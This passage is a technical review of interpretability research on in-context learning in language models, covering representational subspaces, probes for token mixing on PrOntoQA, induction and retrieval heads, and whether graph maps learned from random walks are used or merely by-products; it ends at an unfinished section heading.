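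Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, studied what stays the same when the demonstrations change. Their main task was a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and must answer "moon". Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 74.6% with one demonstration to 88.0% with 24, and barely rose with more.

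The researchers recorded the last token's hidden state for many queries and looked for a subspace made up of the directions of variation that the middle and late layers share. Within it, they computed how similar each pair of concepts was, then compared these similarities between different sets of demonstrations. The agreement increased with the number of demonstrations up to 24, then levelled off. So if "moon" is close to "star" and far from "spoon" after one set, it tends to be after another.

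These similarities probably reflect what the model learned about objects in training. The analysis shows that more examples make the structure more consistent, but without a zero-shot condition it cannot show how much of the structure exists before the first demonstration.

To test whether the model uses the subspace, Xu and colleagues corrupted the prompt and then restored only the part of the hidden state that lies in the subspace:

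$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{corrupted}} + P\,(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Multiplying a state by $P$ keeps its component inside the subspace and discards the rest. If the clean state is (5, 2), the corrupted state is (1, 7) and the subspace is the horizontal axis, the patched state is (5, 7). The table shows how much of the right answer's lost log-probability the patch recovered at the most effective layer, with 24 demonstrations.

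| What the researchers corrupted | Most effective layer, of 80 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the demonstrations | About 40 | 90.9% |
| Answers in the demonstrations | About 40 | 87.8% |
| Query | About 42 | 98.2% |

Patching a random subspace of the same size recovered far less, but this control is rather weak. The researchers had selected their subspace from the directions in which hidden states vary most between queries, so it was bound to carry much of the query's identity, which may explain the 98.2%. A random subspace with the same amount of variation would be a fairer comparison. Recovery after corrupted demonstrations is more informative, because the researchers did not select directions by how well they separate good demonstrations from bad ones.

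Removing the subspace lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, dividing its probability by more than 2.7. Keeping only the subspace preserved performance in most layers. The subspace is therefore nearly sufficient, but the model can partly do without it. Removing it did less damage with more demonstrations. Xu and colleagues interpret this as more robust reliance on the subspace, but it could equally mean that additional demonstrations give the model other ways to reach the answer.

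The last intervention tested the relations between concepts. The researchers took the difference between the hidden states of two concepts under one set of demonstrations, rotated it to fit the subspace of a second set, and added it to the hidden state of one of the concepts there. This shifted the model's preference towards the other concept almost as strongly as a difference taken from the second set itself. The relations therefore affect the model's output and are not only a measurable pattern in its hidden states.

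Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, trained a model's higher layers towards an arrangement of hidden states like that of the re-sorted reviews, in which a rule for sentiment learned on films also works on books. The task required the model to infer from a single mistake that all the rules it had been following had reversed. Sessions in which it made this inference became 2.7 times as common after the training. The result suggests that such an arrangement helps, but because the training changed the model's weights, it does not show that demonstrations help in the same way.

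### Where the results conflict

Doimo and colleagues found that demonstrations mainly reshape early layers, while Xiong and colleagues found large changes in the final one. Part of this difference comes from how they measured change, since labels can become easier to separate without forming clusters. The tasks also differed. Llama 3 8B could answer most MMLU questions without demonstrations, so demonstrations could add little to its late layers, whereas a model can't predict labels based on an arbitrary direction until it has seen examples.

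Results can also differ because a model represents the task and prepares its answer at different depths. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) replaced the labels in the demonstrations with symbols. From layer 24, the main directions of the hidden states corresponded to the original label words, but the symbols the model had to produce appeared only at layer 45. Someone who examined only layer 30 would conclude that the model had identified the meaning but not the answer.

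*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the correlation of 0.83 that Xiong and colleagues report between manifold capacity and accuracy. Both studies measured capacity in the final layer, so a difference in layer or measure does not explain the conflict. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues had a model sort sentences into five emotions. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples they drew, yet capacity hardly changed. Even the worst prompts produced higher capacity than an instruction without demonstrations, although the instruction gave better accuracy than prompts with five demonstrations.

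However, the two groups compared different things. Xiong and colleagues compared easy and hard labels, short and long prompts, and different models. For each combination they pooled 200 prompts with different examples, so their correlation cannot show whether one set of demonstrations produces more separable hidden states than another. Kirsanov and colleagues kept the task and the number of demonstrations fixed and varied only the examples. Separability may well depend on the task and the number of demonstrations, while sensitivity to the choice of examples may come mostly from how well the hidden states line up with the model's fixed output step. That would also help explain why contextual calibration worked on GPT-3 without changing the hidden states.

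The worst scores may have a simpler explanation, which is that most prompts did not show the model every permitted answer. If the researchers drew five examples at random from five equally common emotions, only about 4% of the sets would include all five labels. A model that gave the same label every time would score 20%, so a score below 10% suggests that the model often answered with a word outside the list. As Kirsanov and colleagues argue, such answers are a failure of output rather than of separability, but an instruction listing the five emotions might prevent many of them. The researchers also extend their conclusion to order sensitivity, although their experiment varied the examples and did not test reordering separately.

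## Whether demonstrations increase token mixing between related entities

Demonstrations could help a model by making attention move more information between tokens of related entities. Dutta and colleagues found no significant difference in this movement between prompts with and without demonstrations in Llama-2 7B. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found that the effect of some attention heads on the answer grew up to eightfold as demonstrations were added. Both results can be right because the studies measured different things at different tokens.

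### Reasoning about invented entities

Dutta and colleagues used problems from PrOntoQA, a dataset about made-up categories. A typical problem looks like this:

```
Lempuses are tumpuses. Tumpuses are cold. Max is a lempus.
True or false: Max is cold. Let us think step by step.
```

A correct solution begins with two facts the model can copy from the problem: Max is a lempus, and lempuses are tumpuses. The next fact, that Max is a tumpus, requires relational inference, which means deriving "A is C" from "A is B" and "B is C". A second inference of the same kind shows that Max is cold, so the statement is true.

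The test uses invented categories because real ones could confound the results. A model learns in training that dogs are animals, so its hidden states for the two words may be related before attention moves any information between them. It is unlikely to have learned anything about lempuses and tumpuses. If the hidden state of "tumpus" contains information about lempuses, attention must have moved it there from elsewhere in the prompt.

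Invented words don't remove every shortcut. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable? (2026)* reports that one can solve every PrOntoQA problem by moving from each category to the linked category that the prompt mentions most often. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model followed the relations. With six demonstrations, Llama-2 7B got every step right on only 35.9% of the problems.

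### A classifier for pairs of words

Dutta and colleagues tested whether information had passed between two words by training classifiers on the words' hidden states. For each pair, they concatenated one hidden state per word, both from the same layer, into a vector of 8,192 numbers. From this vector, a small four-layer neural network predicted whether the prompt linked the words ("Lempuses are tumpuses"), denied a link ("Wumpuses are not red") or left them unrelated. The three kinds of pair were equally common, so guessing would score 33%. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each layer of the model on 28,392 pairs and tested it on 9,204 pairs made of new words, such as "flimjam".

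The relations were already partly readable after the first of Llama's 32 layers. The accuracy of reading them rose gradually, peaked between layers 10 and 15, and then declined, probably because other information accumulated in the same hidden states. The attention heads that write the answer at the final token are all in layer 16 or later, so the model seems to link the entities before it produces the answer. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models (2026)* similarly found that heads that read facts and rules are in earlier layers than heads that determine the next step.

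Peak accuracy did not differ significantly between prompts with no demonstrations and prompts with up to four, but accuracy became less stable as the number of demonstrations increased. Dutta and colleagues suggest that information about the task builds up earlier when there are more demonstrations, but they did not measure this.

They conclude that demonstrations do not boost token mixing, which follows only if several things are true:

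- The classifier's accuracy measures token mixing.
- Any increase in mixing would raise the peak, wherever in the model it happened.
- The peak had room to rise.
- Other models behave like Llama-2 7B.
- Other demonstrations, or the same ones in another order, would give the same result.

### What the classifier can pick up

A classifier can score well by memorising words instead of detecting relations between them. The usual check is a comparison with random labels, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang (2019). This check matters more for a four-layer network than for a linear probe because the network can use its extra capacity to learn spurious correlations, as *Model Internal Sleuthing (2025)* explains. Dutta and colleagues report no such comparison, but they tested their classifier only on words it had not seen in training, so memorising the training words would not have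 helped.

A bigger worry is that the probe may rely on surface cues. *Excess Separability (2026)* notes that a powerful enough probe can recover any property that is computable from the input. It therefore calls for a second control, the best classifier one can build from superficial differences between the groups. In PrOntoQA, related words share a sentence, while unrelated words come from different sentences. Hidden states usually carry some information about position, so the probe could label two words as related because they are close together. A cue like this would produce the result that Dutta and colleagues report, because adding demonstrations does not change the distance between words in the query.

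Linear classifiers failed on the task, and the researchers infer that information moves between the tokens in a non-linear way. There is a simpler explanation. Suppose the first word has the value $a$ and the second the value $b$, each either 1 or −1, and the words are related if the values match. A linear classifier gives the pair the score

$$w_1 a + w_2 b$$

The related pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), get opposite scores, and so do the unrelated pairs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no cut-off on the score can separate the two groups. The product $ab$ does separate them, because it is 1 for related pairs and −1 for unrelated pairs. Comparing two words therefore requires a non-linear classifier, even if attention has copied the information unchanged.

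The linear failure is evidence against cues that a single word could supply, such as whether the second word is an adjective, but not against distance, because judging distance also requires a comparison.

The classifier also covers only relations that appear in a single sentence. The researchers labelled "lempus" and "tumpus" as related but did not test whether the hidden states linked Max to tumpuses, the relation the model has to infer. Even a perfect measure of mixing between directly related entities would not show whether demonstrations help the model combine those relations.

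### Timing and saturation

A peak says how readable a relation becomes, but not when. The invented accuracies below, in percent, have the same peak.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Four demonstrations | 65 | 80 | 75 | 65 | 60 |

With demonstrations, the relation here becomes fully readable eight layers sooner, which would give the model more layers in which to use it. The remark about task information building up earlier does not show whether this happened, because it is about the task rather than the relations between entities. The instability is also hard to interpret, because each layer has its own classifier and jumps between layers could come from training the classifiers.

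Accuracy can also stay level because the signal was already strong enough for the classifier to detect. Suppose attention adds $\alpha$ times the first word's vector to the second word's hidden state. If the classifier can already recognise the first word when $\alpha$ is 0.2, accuracy won't improve when demonstrations raise $\alpha$ to 0.4, even though attention now moves twice as much. This can happen well below 100% accuracy if the remaining errors have some other cause, such as inconsistent labels. Classifier accuracy therefore shows whether a relation is readable but is a poor measure of how strong the signal is.

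### When only the format changes

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise synonyms, antonyms, more general terms, more specific terms and unrelated pairs. The training prompts used three neutral sentences, such as "The word happy relates to sad". The researchers then tested the same probes on a new sentence, "happy occurs with sad", and on the two words alone. They report both the peak accuracy and the average over layers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

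| Format | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences used in training | 72 | 84 |
| New sentence | 47 | 92 |
| Two words alone | 55 | 74 |

Diera and Scherp call the peak largely stable, which understates a rise of 8 points and a fall of 10. In every format, at least one layer still gave accurate results, but the average over layers fell by 25 and 17 points. Someone who looked only at the peak for the new sentence would conclude that the change did no harm.

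The researchers attribute the lower averages to the probes rather than to a loss of information. This is plausible, because they did not retrain the probes, and even a uniform shift of the hidden states can make a probe trained before the shift fail. Retraining the probes on each format would show whether the information was still there.

The study varied the format rather than the demonstrations, so it cannot show that demonstrations leave relations unchanged. It also tested relations that hold in any prompt, such as "happy" and "sad" being opposites, which would probably stay the same if the wording changed. The relation between lempuses and tumpuses is different because it is defined only in this prompt.

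When Diera and Scherp reversed the two words and changed the label to match, the probe's accuracy for more specific terms fell from 89% to 65%. The probe had partly learned that the words were related without learning which was broader. The inference depends on this direction, because lempuses being tumpuses doesn't imply that tumpuses are lempuses, but Dutta and colleagues' label for related pairs doesn't record it.

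### Other models and other demonstrations

Llama-2 7B dates from 2023, and newer models may not store relations where Dutta and colleagues looked. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models (2026)* studied Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models and found that they route information through tokens at the boundaries between parts of a problem. If information about two entities is combined at such a token, demonstrations could increase the mixing there without affecting a classifier that receives only the entities themselves as input. However, that study analysed only prompts that the models answered correctly, whereas Llama-2 7B failed on most of the problems it was given.

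The kind of relation also matters. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models (2026)* found that the success of linear probes varies widely between relations, and that cues in the wording do not fully explain why. A result for "is a" may therefore not hold for "is next to". But *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* gives some support for a wider pattern. It also found, on a task about positions in a graph, that probe accuracy hardly changed with more demonstrations, while attention at the final token shifted.

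The narrow range of demonstrations tested is the main reason to doubt that the result generalizes. Dutta and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations but describe no test with different sets or orders. The six in their published prompts reuse invented names in different roles. For example, a gorpus is small in the first, discordant in the second and a kind of yumpus in the fourth. Some attention heads, mostly in the first half of the model, retrieved the answer word from a demonstration in which it had a different role. Demonstrations that share no names with the query might therefore result in different information in the entities' hidden states.

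The order of demonstrations could also matter. In one example, the final token attended to the matching step in each of the second to sixth demonstrations, and it attended more to the steps nearer the end of the prompt. Moving a demonstration would probably change how much attention it gets, although this is attention from the final token, not between entities.

The demonstrations also show the model what the problems alone do not, namely the format of a solution and the convention that whatever does not follow counts as false. In three of the six, the answer is "False" although nothing in the problem contradicts the statement. For example, one problem says that gorpuses are discordant and earthy, and the solution concludes that it is false that Max, a gorpus, is small. Learning the format and the convention does not require a better representation of which creatures are which, so demonstrations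 could raise accuracy a good deal without any additional mixing. Dutta and colleagues do not report how accuracy changed between zero and four demonstrations, so it is unclear how large the improvement was.

### Attention heads whose effect grows

Wessel's task has no stated relations. The model sees triples of unrelated words and has to complete the last one:

```
lamp^river^lamp
stone^green^stone
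chair^music^
```

The rule here is to repeat the first word, so the answer is "chair". Under the other rule, which repeats the second word, it would be "music". Gemma 2 2B was right 17% of the time with one demonstration of the first rule, 93% with four, and 99% with ten.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) had identified three groups of heads that handle such rules. Abstraction heads, in early layers, turn words into variables based on how the words relate, for example by marking the second "lamp" as a repeat of the first word. Induction heads predict the next variable in the pattern, and retrieval heads look up the word it stands for. Wessel measured how these heads' effects changed with the number of demonstrations in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B.

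The measurement for an induction head uses two prompts with the same answer but different rules. If the first is "lamp^river^lamp" followed by "chair^music^", the second is "river^lamp^lamp" followed by "music^chair^". The answer to both is "chair". Wessel copied one head's output at the final token from the first prompt into the second. If that head carries the rule "repeat the first word", the second prompt's answer should move towards "music". With $z$ for the score the model gives a word before it converts scores into probabilities, the head's contribution is

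$$\big[z(\text{music}) - z(\text{chair})\big]_{\text{patched}} - \big[z(\text{music}) - z(\text{chair})\big]_{\text{unpatched}}$$

The eightfold growth occurs in one induction head in Gemma, whose contribution rises from 0.9 to 7.4 for the rule that repeats the second word. A contribution of 0.9 multiplies the odds of one word over the other by $e^{0.9} \approx 2.5$, and one of 7.4 multiplies them by about 1,600. For each type of head, the table shows the one that contributed most with ten demonstrations, averaged over both rules.

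| Model | Type of head | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Abstraction | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.73 | 2.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Induction | 1.40 | 2.73 | 5.78 | 9.02 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Retrieval | 0.82 | 2.48 | 3.94 | 6.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abstraction | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Induction | 1.47 | 2.55 | 4.60 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retrieval | 2.58 | 3.75 | 5.42 | 7.47 |
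| Qwen3 4B | Abstraction | 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3 4B | Induction | 2.20 | 3.51 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 4B | Retrieval | 1.19 | 2.18 | 3.26 | 3.69 |

Heads generally contributed more as the number of demonstrations grew, but Qwen's leading induction head contributed less with ten demonstrations than with one. The effects of abstraction heads are harder to compare across prompt lengths, because Wessel patched these heads at the third word of every demonstration, which meant one position in the shortest prompts and ten in the longest. Gemma's leading abstraction head had four times the effect in the longest prompts, but it was patched at ten times as many positions. Wessel always patched induction and retrieval heads at the final token, so the number of patched positions did not vary for them.

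Part of the growth simply reflects the improvement in accuracy. As the model improves, the gap between the two words' scores widens, and some heads have to contribute more to widen it. It is more informative that mostly the same heads contributed most throughout. In both Gemma and Llama, four of the top five induction heads were the same at one, two, four and ten demonstrations, although in Qwen only one was.

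### From 1% to 56%

Wessel also tested whether the heads' outputs could replace the demonstrations. The zero-shot prompt contained only the unfinished triple, such as "chair^music^", so nothing in it indicated a rule, and Gemma followed the first-word rule 1% of the time. Wessel then copied in the outputs of 7 induction heads and 9 retrieval heads from a prompt with ten demonstrations and the same final words, and the figure rose to 56%. Copying the outputs of the same number of other heads, picked at random, had no effect. When the outputs came from a prompt with the other rule, Gemma tended to complete the same triple with "music" instead.

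Some of the gain may come from copying the answer. The retrieval heads had processed the same final words in the longer prompt, so their outputs could already favour "chair", and patching them alone gave 18%. The induction heads provide better evidence for a transferable rule. Patching only these raised the score to 31%, or to 23% when the longer prompt shared no words with the unfinished triple. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 36% with shared words and 39% without, so sharing words did not help there.

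A function vector had an even larger effect. Added to the final token's hidden state at layer 12, it raised Gemma's score from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when Wessel disabled the retrieval heads. The vector evidently signals which word to retrieve, but the model still needs the later heads to retrieve it. Reaching 86% took 25 times the vector's normal size, and at normal size the score was only 2%. The result shows that the later heads can respond to such a signal, but a vector that strong does not closely reproduce what ten demonstrations do.

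### Why both results can hold

Dutta and colleagues tested whether a classifier can read a relation, while Wessel measured how much certain heads change the answer. If attention strengthens a signal that the classifier can already read, the classifier's accuracy stays level while the heads' effect on the answer grows. The doubling of $\alpha$ above would produce this pattern.

The studies also examined different tokens. Dutta and colleagues looked at the words that a statement relates, while Wessel's induction and retrieval heads act at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Demonstrations could change how the model uses the link between "lempus" and "tumpus" at the final token without changing the link itself.

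The most important difference may be the information the demonstrations supplied. In PrOntoQA, the query contains every relation, so the model can link the entities without demonstrations, whereas in Wessel's task only the demonstrations contain the rule. Demonstrations might therefore increase token mixing in a task where they define the relation, an effect that PrOntoQA could not show.

This reconciliation is an inference, because neither study applied the other's measure, and they used different models and tasks. One could test it on PrOntoQA by disabling the heads that carry information between related entities, with and without demonstrations. If demonstrations leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged but make the answer depend more on those heads, both accounts are right. Repeating the test with several sets of demonstrations, each in several orders, would show whether the result depends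 on the six demonstrations Dutta and colleagues used.

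## Whether a structure learned from the prompt is represented and used

PrOntoQA problems state each relation in its own sentence, but a prompt can also define relations only through examples. After reading enough examples, a model may hold something like a map of these relations in its hidden states. Several groups have studied one such task, and they disagree about whether the map helps the model answer or is only a byproduct.

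### The graph-tracing task

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed unrelated words on a grid, for example like this:

```
apple   bird    car     egg
code    milk    plane   opera
box     sand    sun     mango
rock    math    phone   house
```

The model never sees the grid. Its prompt is a random walk, in which each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the word before:

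```
apple bird milk sand sun plane opera
```

The model's task is to continue the walk. After "opera", the valid next words are "egg", "plane" and "mango". Accuracy is the total probability that the model gives to valid next words, so 0.4 for "egg", 0.3 for "mango" and 0.1 for "plane" would score 0.8. Each step of the walk is in effect a demonstration that two words are neighbours.

Park and colleagues averaged Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for each word over the word's recent occurrences and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. The plot showed no grid after a short walk, but after a long one, neighbours on the grid were also neighbours in the plot. The same happened with words on a ring and on a hexagonal lattice, and in other Llama and Gemma models. In the ring experiment, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as one might expect of two fruits,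 but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

An arrangement learned from the prompt can coexist with the old one. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order, the first two components of the hidden states still showed the calendar order, and the shuffled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Given enough context, the model's predictions still followed the shuffled order, so the most prominent pattern in the hidden states did not determine the answer.

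### Measuring the map

Plots in two dimensions can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured how similar neighbours are with the Dirichlet energy:

$$E_G(H) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average hidden state of word $i$ at one layer, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar hidden states. It is also zero when all words have the same hidden state, which would not be a map, so it helps to divide the energy by the same sum taken over all pairs of words.

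As the walk grew longer, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues inferred that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict. They suggested that the model does something like searching for the lowest-energy arrangement.

They considered a simpler explanation, which is that the model copies words it has already seen. If a model could name a valid neighbour of any word that had appeared once, then with $n$ words its accuracy after $l$ steps would be roughly

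$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

With 25 words and 100 steps, a model that copied perfectly after one appearance would reach 98% accuracy. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then much faster, which doesn't fit copying that requires two appearances either. These comparisons rule out copying that becomes perfect after one or two appearances, but not copying that strengthens each time a pair of words recurs, which would also start slowly.

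Park and colleagues also tried to move the model to another position on the grid. They took the hidden state at the last word of the walk, such as "opera", and set its first two principal components to their average values for another word, such as "rock". The most probable next word was then a neighbour of the new word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random vector. Changing three components raised the figure to 68%.

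These few directions clearly affect the model's predictions, but the model may not use them as a map, because they also distinguish the words from one another. Changing them may lead later layers to process the current word as "rock". The model could then make its predictions by copying the words that followed "rock" earlier.

### Copying and neighbour mixing

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that the model doesn't need a map of the graph to predict the next word in a random walk. An induction circuit predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the prompt. In a random walk, any word that followed A earlier is one of A's neighbours, so the circuit's predictions are always valid.

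The circuit could also produce the map as a by-product. Its previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state, and in a walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's hidden state contains a little information about all its neighbours, which makes the hidden states of neighbouring words more similar.

Four words on a line, A–B–C–D, are enough to show the effect. Suppose their vectors start at right angles to one another with length 1, so that every pair is equally far apart. Each word then adds half of each neighbour's vector to its own:

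| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) |
| D | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.5, 1) |

After the mixing, the difference between A and B is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0), and its squared length is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The squared distances from A to B, C and D were all 2 before the mixing and are now 0.75, 2.25 and 2.5, which matches their order on the line. The three neighbouring pairs' share of the total squared distance between all pairs has fallen from half to 26%. The energy has fallen sharply, although the example involves no search for a structure and no prediction.

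Arditi used a slightly different rule, in which each word adds the average of its neighbours. On the line this gives 0.5, 2.5 and 4. When Arditi applied the rule once to 16 random vectors, with neighbours taken from a 4-by-4 grid, the grid was plainly visible in a plot of the results. Llama's hidden states showed signs of the same mixing. The states for a given word formed separate clusters depending on the word before it, and each cluster lay between the averages for the two words.

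To test whether the circuit matters for the task, Arditi ranked Llama's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they behave like each half of an induction circuit and set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero. The table gives approximate accuracy on walks of 1,400 words. Choosing one of the 16 words at random would score about 0.19.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 other heads, at random | 0.85 |
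| 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Removing 32 induction heads cut accuracy by more than half, but the plot still showed the grid, so a clear map is not enough for the task. Removing 32 previous-token heads made the grid disappear as well. That fits the mixing account, but it does not show whether the model uses the map, because the same heads also supply the information that induction heads need.

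Park and colleagues' observation about timing also fits this account. If the first half of the circuit creates the map and the second half produces the answers, the map can appear before accuracy rises without causing the rise.

These heads do not fully explain the results. Without the top 32 induction heads, accuracy still improved as the walk grew longer, so the model was still learning from the prompt through weaker induction heads or some other mechanism. Arditi points out that real attention heads transform the vectors they pass on, whereas the simple rule adds them unchanged. Previous-token heads also work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes visible only after many words.

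### Why the map takes time to form

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer an explanation for the delay in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They assume that each word's attention is some mixture of four patterns: attention to earlier occurrences of the same word, to its neighbours in the graph, to all words equally, and to the first token. These patterns account for more than 70% of the attention connections in Llama 3.1 8B. Under this assumption, they prove that a word's hidden states settle on a single vector as the walk continues, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the position. A stable average over a word's neighbours therefore takes many visits.

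Each layer then mixes the vectors again, which strengthens patterns that change gradually across the graph relative to patterns that differ sharply between neighbours. In the four-word example, one round of mixing multiplies the gradual change from A to D by 1.31 and an alternating pattern by 0.19. After two rounds, the gradual pattern is 47 times as strong as the alternating one. A plot of the gradual patterns looks like the graph.

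On this account, energy falls because of repeated mixing, not because the model is trying to minimize it. Yang, Tanaka and Hu note that a process aimed at low energy could easily reach it by giving every word the same representation, which doesn't happen. In Llama, total energy fell from layer to layer while the energy in the most gradual patterns rose, as they had predicted.

Their theory takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why a model attends to neighbours. It also addresses only how the map forms, leaving open whether later layers use it.

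Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, deleted the map to test whether the model uses it. Across ten walks with the same words in the same places, three directions captured most of the variation in where the map lay. Removing them from Llama's hidden states lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Removing 32 of the heads that Arditi studied lowered it to 28%, and removing both the heads and the directions lowered it to 20%, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the map is part of how these heads help the model, not a by-product.

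Xu and colleagues compared deleting the map with deleting random directions. This control is too weak to show that the model uses the map, because random directions contain almost none of the differences between the 16 words. Deleting the map may have made it harder for the model to identify the current word, which would also harm copying. A fairer comparison would remove directions that distinguish the words equally well but are unrelated to their positions on the grid.

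Another of Ransome's results supports neighbour mixing. Maps of the same words in the same places on the grid lay in nearly the same directions, but rearranging the words moved the map to almost unrelated directions. One would expect this if each word's hidden state contains parts of its neighbours' vectors, because rearranging the words gives each one different neighbours.

### Two graphs in one prompt

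Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues argue that both accounts are right. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), they prompted Llama 3.1 8B with a mix of walks on a 4-by-4 grid and walks on a ring of 16 words. Each stretch of 100 tokens came from one graph or the other. They reasoned that if the model only copies recent transitions, its hidden states should contain a single blend of the two graphs.

When the grid and the ring used the same words and contributed equally to the prompt, both structures appeared in the principal components. The researchers conclude that the model holds the two graphs in orthogonal subspaces, meaning that every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. In principle, this would let the model change its representation of one graph without disturbing the other.

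This evidence is weaker than it sounds because principal components are at right angles by definition, so finding two structures in different components does not show that the model separates them. The published plots show the links of both graphs over the same projections, and the researchers leave measuring the angles between subspaces to later work. Their version of the Dirichlet energy should fall as a map forms, but it rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with a long one, a change well within the reported uncertainty of 0.076. Neighbour mixing could also produce traces of both graphs, since each word sometimes follows a neighbour on the grid and sometimes one on the ring.

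Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that the model needed more context to follow the grid than the ring. The grid is more complex, with 24 links to the ring's 16, and they take the result as a sign that the model evaluates whole structures and needs more evidence for complex ones. They argue that copying would treat both alike. But a walk spreads its steps over all the links in both directions, so a given transition makes up one step in 48 on the grid and one in 32 on the ring. A copying mechanism that strengthens with repetition would therefore also be slower on the grid.

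Their interventions bear more directly on what the model uses. They paired a grid prompt with a ring prompt that ended in the same word, and scored the model's preference for the grid:

$$\Delta = \text{mean score of the word's grid neighbours} - \text{mean score of its ring neighbours}$$

They then copied the last token's hidden state from the grid prompt into the ring prompt. This transferred 60% of the difference in preference between the two prompts at layer 16 of 32, 86% at layer 26, and 99% at layer 30. In the late layers, the patched state also favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the word in the ring prompt, which the researchers see as evidence against simple copying.

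However, those pairs were missing only from the ring prompt. The hidden state came from a 1,400-token grid prompt, which would usually have contained them many times, so the state could already have held an answer copied by an induction circuit. Near-complete transfer at layer 30 is also unsurprising, because only one layer remains to change the prediction.

The better evidence comes from adding a single vector. The researchers averaged the last token's hidden states over 1,000 grid prompts, subtracted the average over 1,000 ring prompts, and added five times the difference to new ring prompts. The table shows how much of the difference in preference between grid and ring prompts this recovered, averaged over layers 20 to 28. Zero means no effect, and 1 means the model now favours the grid as much on a ring prompt as on a grid prompt.

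| Vector added | Effect |
|---|---|
| Grid minus ring | 0.449 |
| Grid minus ring, subtracted instead of added | −0.192 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.019 |
| Difference after shuffling the "grid" and "ring" labels | −0.006 |

The controls show that neither the size of the change nor the way of computing the vector explains the effect. The same vector was used for all prompts, so it can't contain the answer to a particular one. The model therefore seems to represent which of the two graphs it is following, and this affects its predictions. But the score would also rise if the vector only made ring neighbours less likely. The vector had much less influence on grid neighbours that the ring prompt had never shown, so it may mainly reduce the model's reliance on the ring and add little information about the grid.

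Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and some representation of the overall structure work together. This is plausible, but their results support the role of copying more firmly than the role of such a representation.

### When copying is not enough

A model can continue a walk by copying, so this task is a poor test of whether it uses a map. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, therefore changed the task in two ways. They tested three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights and OLMo 2 with 13 billion, using grids and lines of 16 and 25 words.

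The first experiment compared immediate and delayed prediction. One version of the prompt put the walk at the start of the model's reply, so the model only had to continue it. The other put the walk in the user's message and asked for the next word, so several formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer. The models reliably named a valid word in the first version but struggled in the second.

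The words' hidden states reflected the grid or line about equally well in both versions, and if anything slightly better in the one where the models struggled, so a worse representation does not explain the difference. This held for both the Dirichlet energy and the correlation between distances in the hidden states and distances on the grid. Longer walks did not help.

An induction circuit would behave in the same way. When the prompt ends with the walk, the last token is the current word, and the circuit can look up what followed that word earlier. After a delay, the last token is a formatting marker, which no word of the walk has followed. To answer correctly, the model would have to move information about the current word to the marker's position and look up the word's neighbours from there. The model could therefore be failing at moving this information rather than at using a learned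 map of the words.

### A rule that requires the layout

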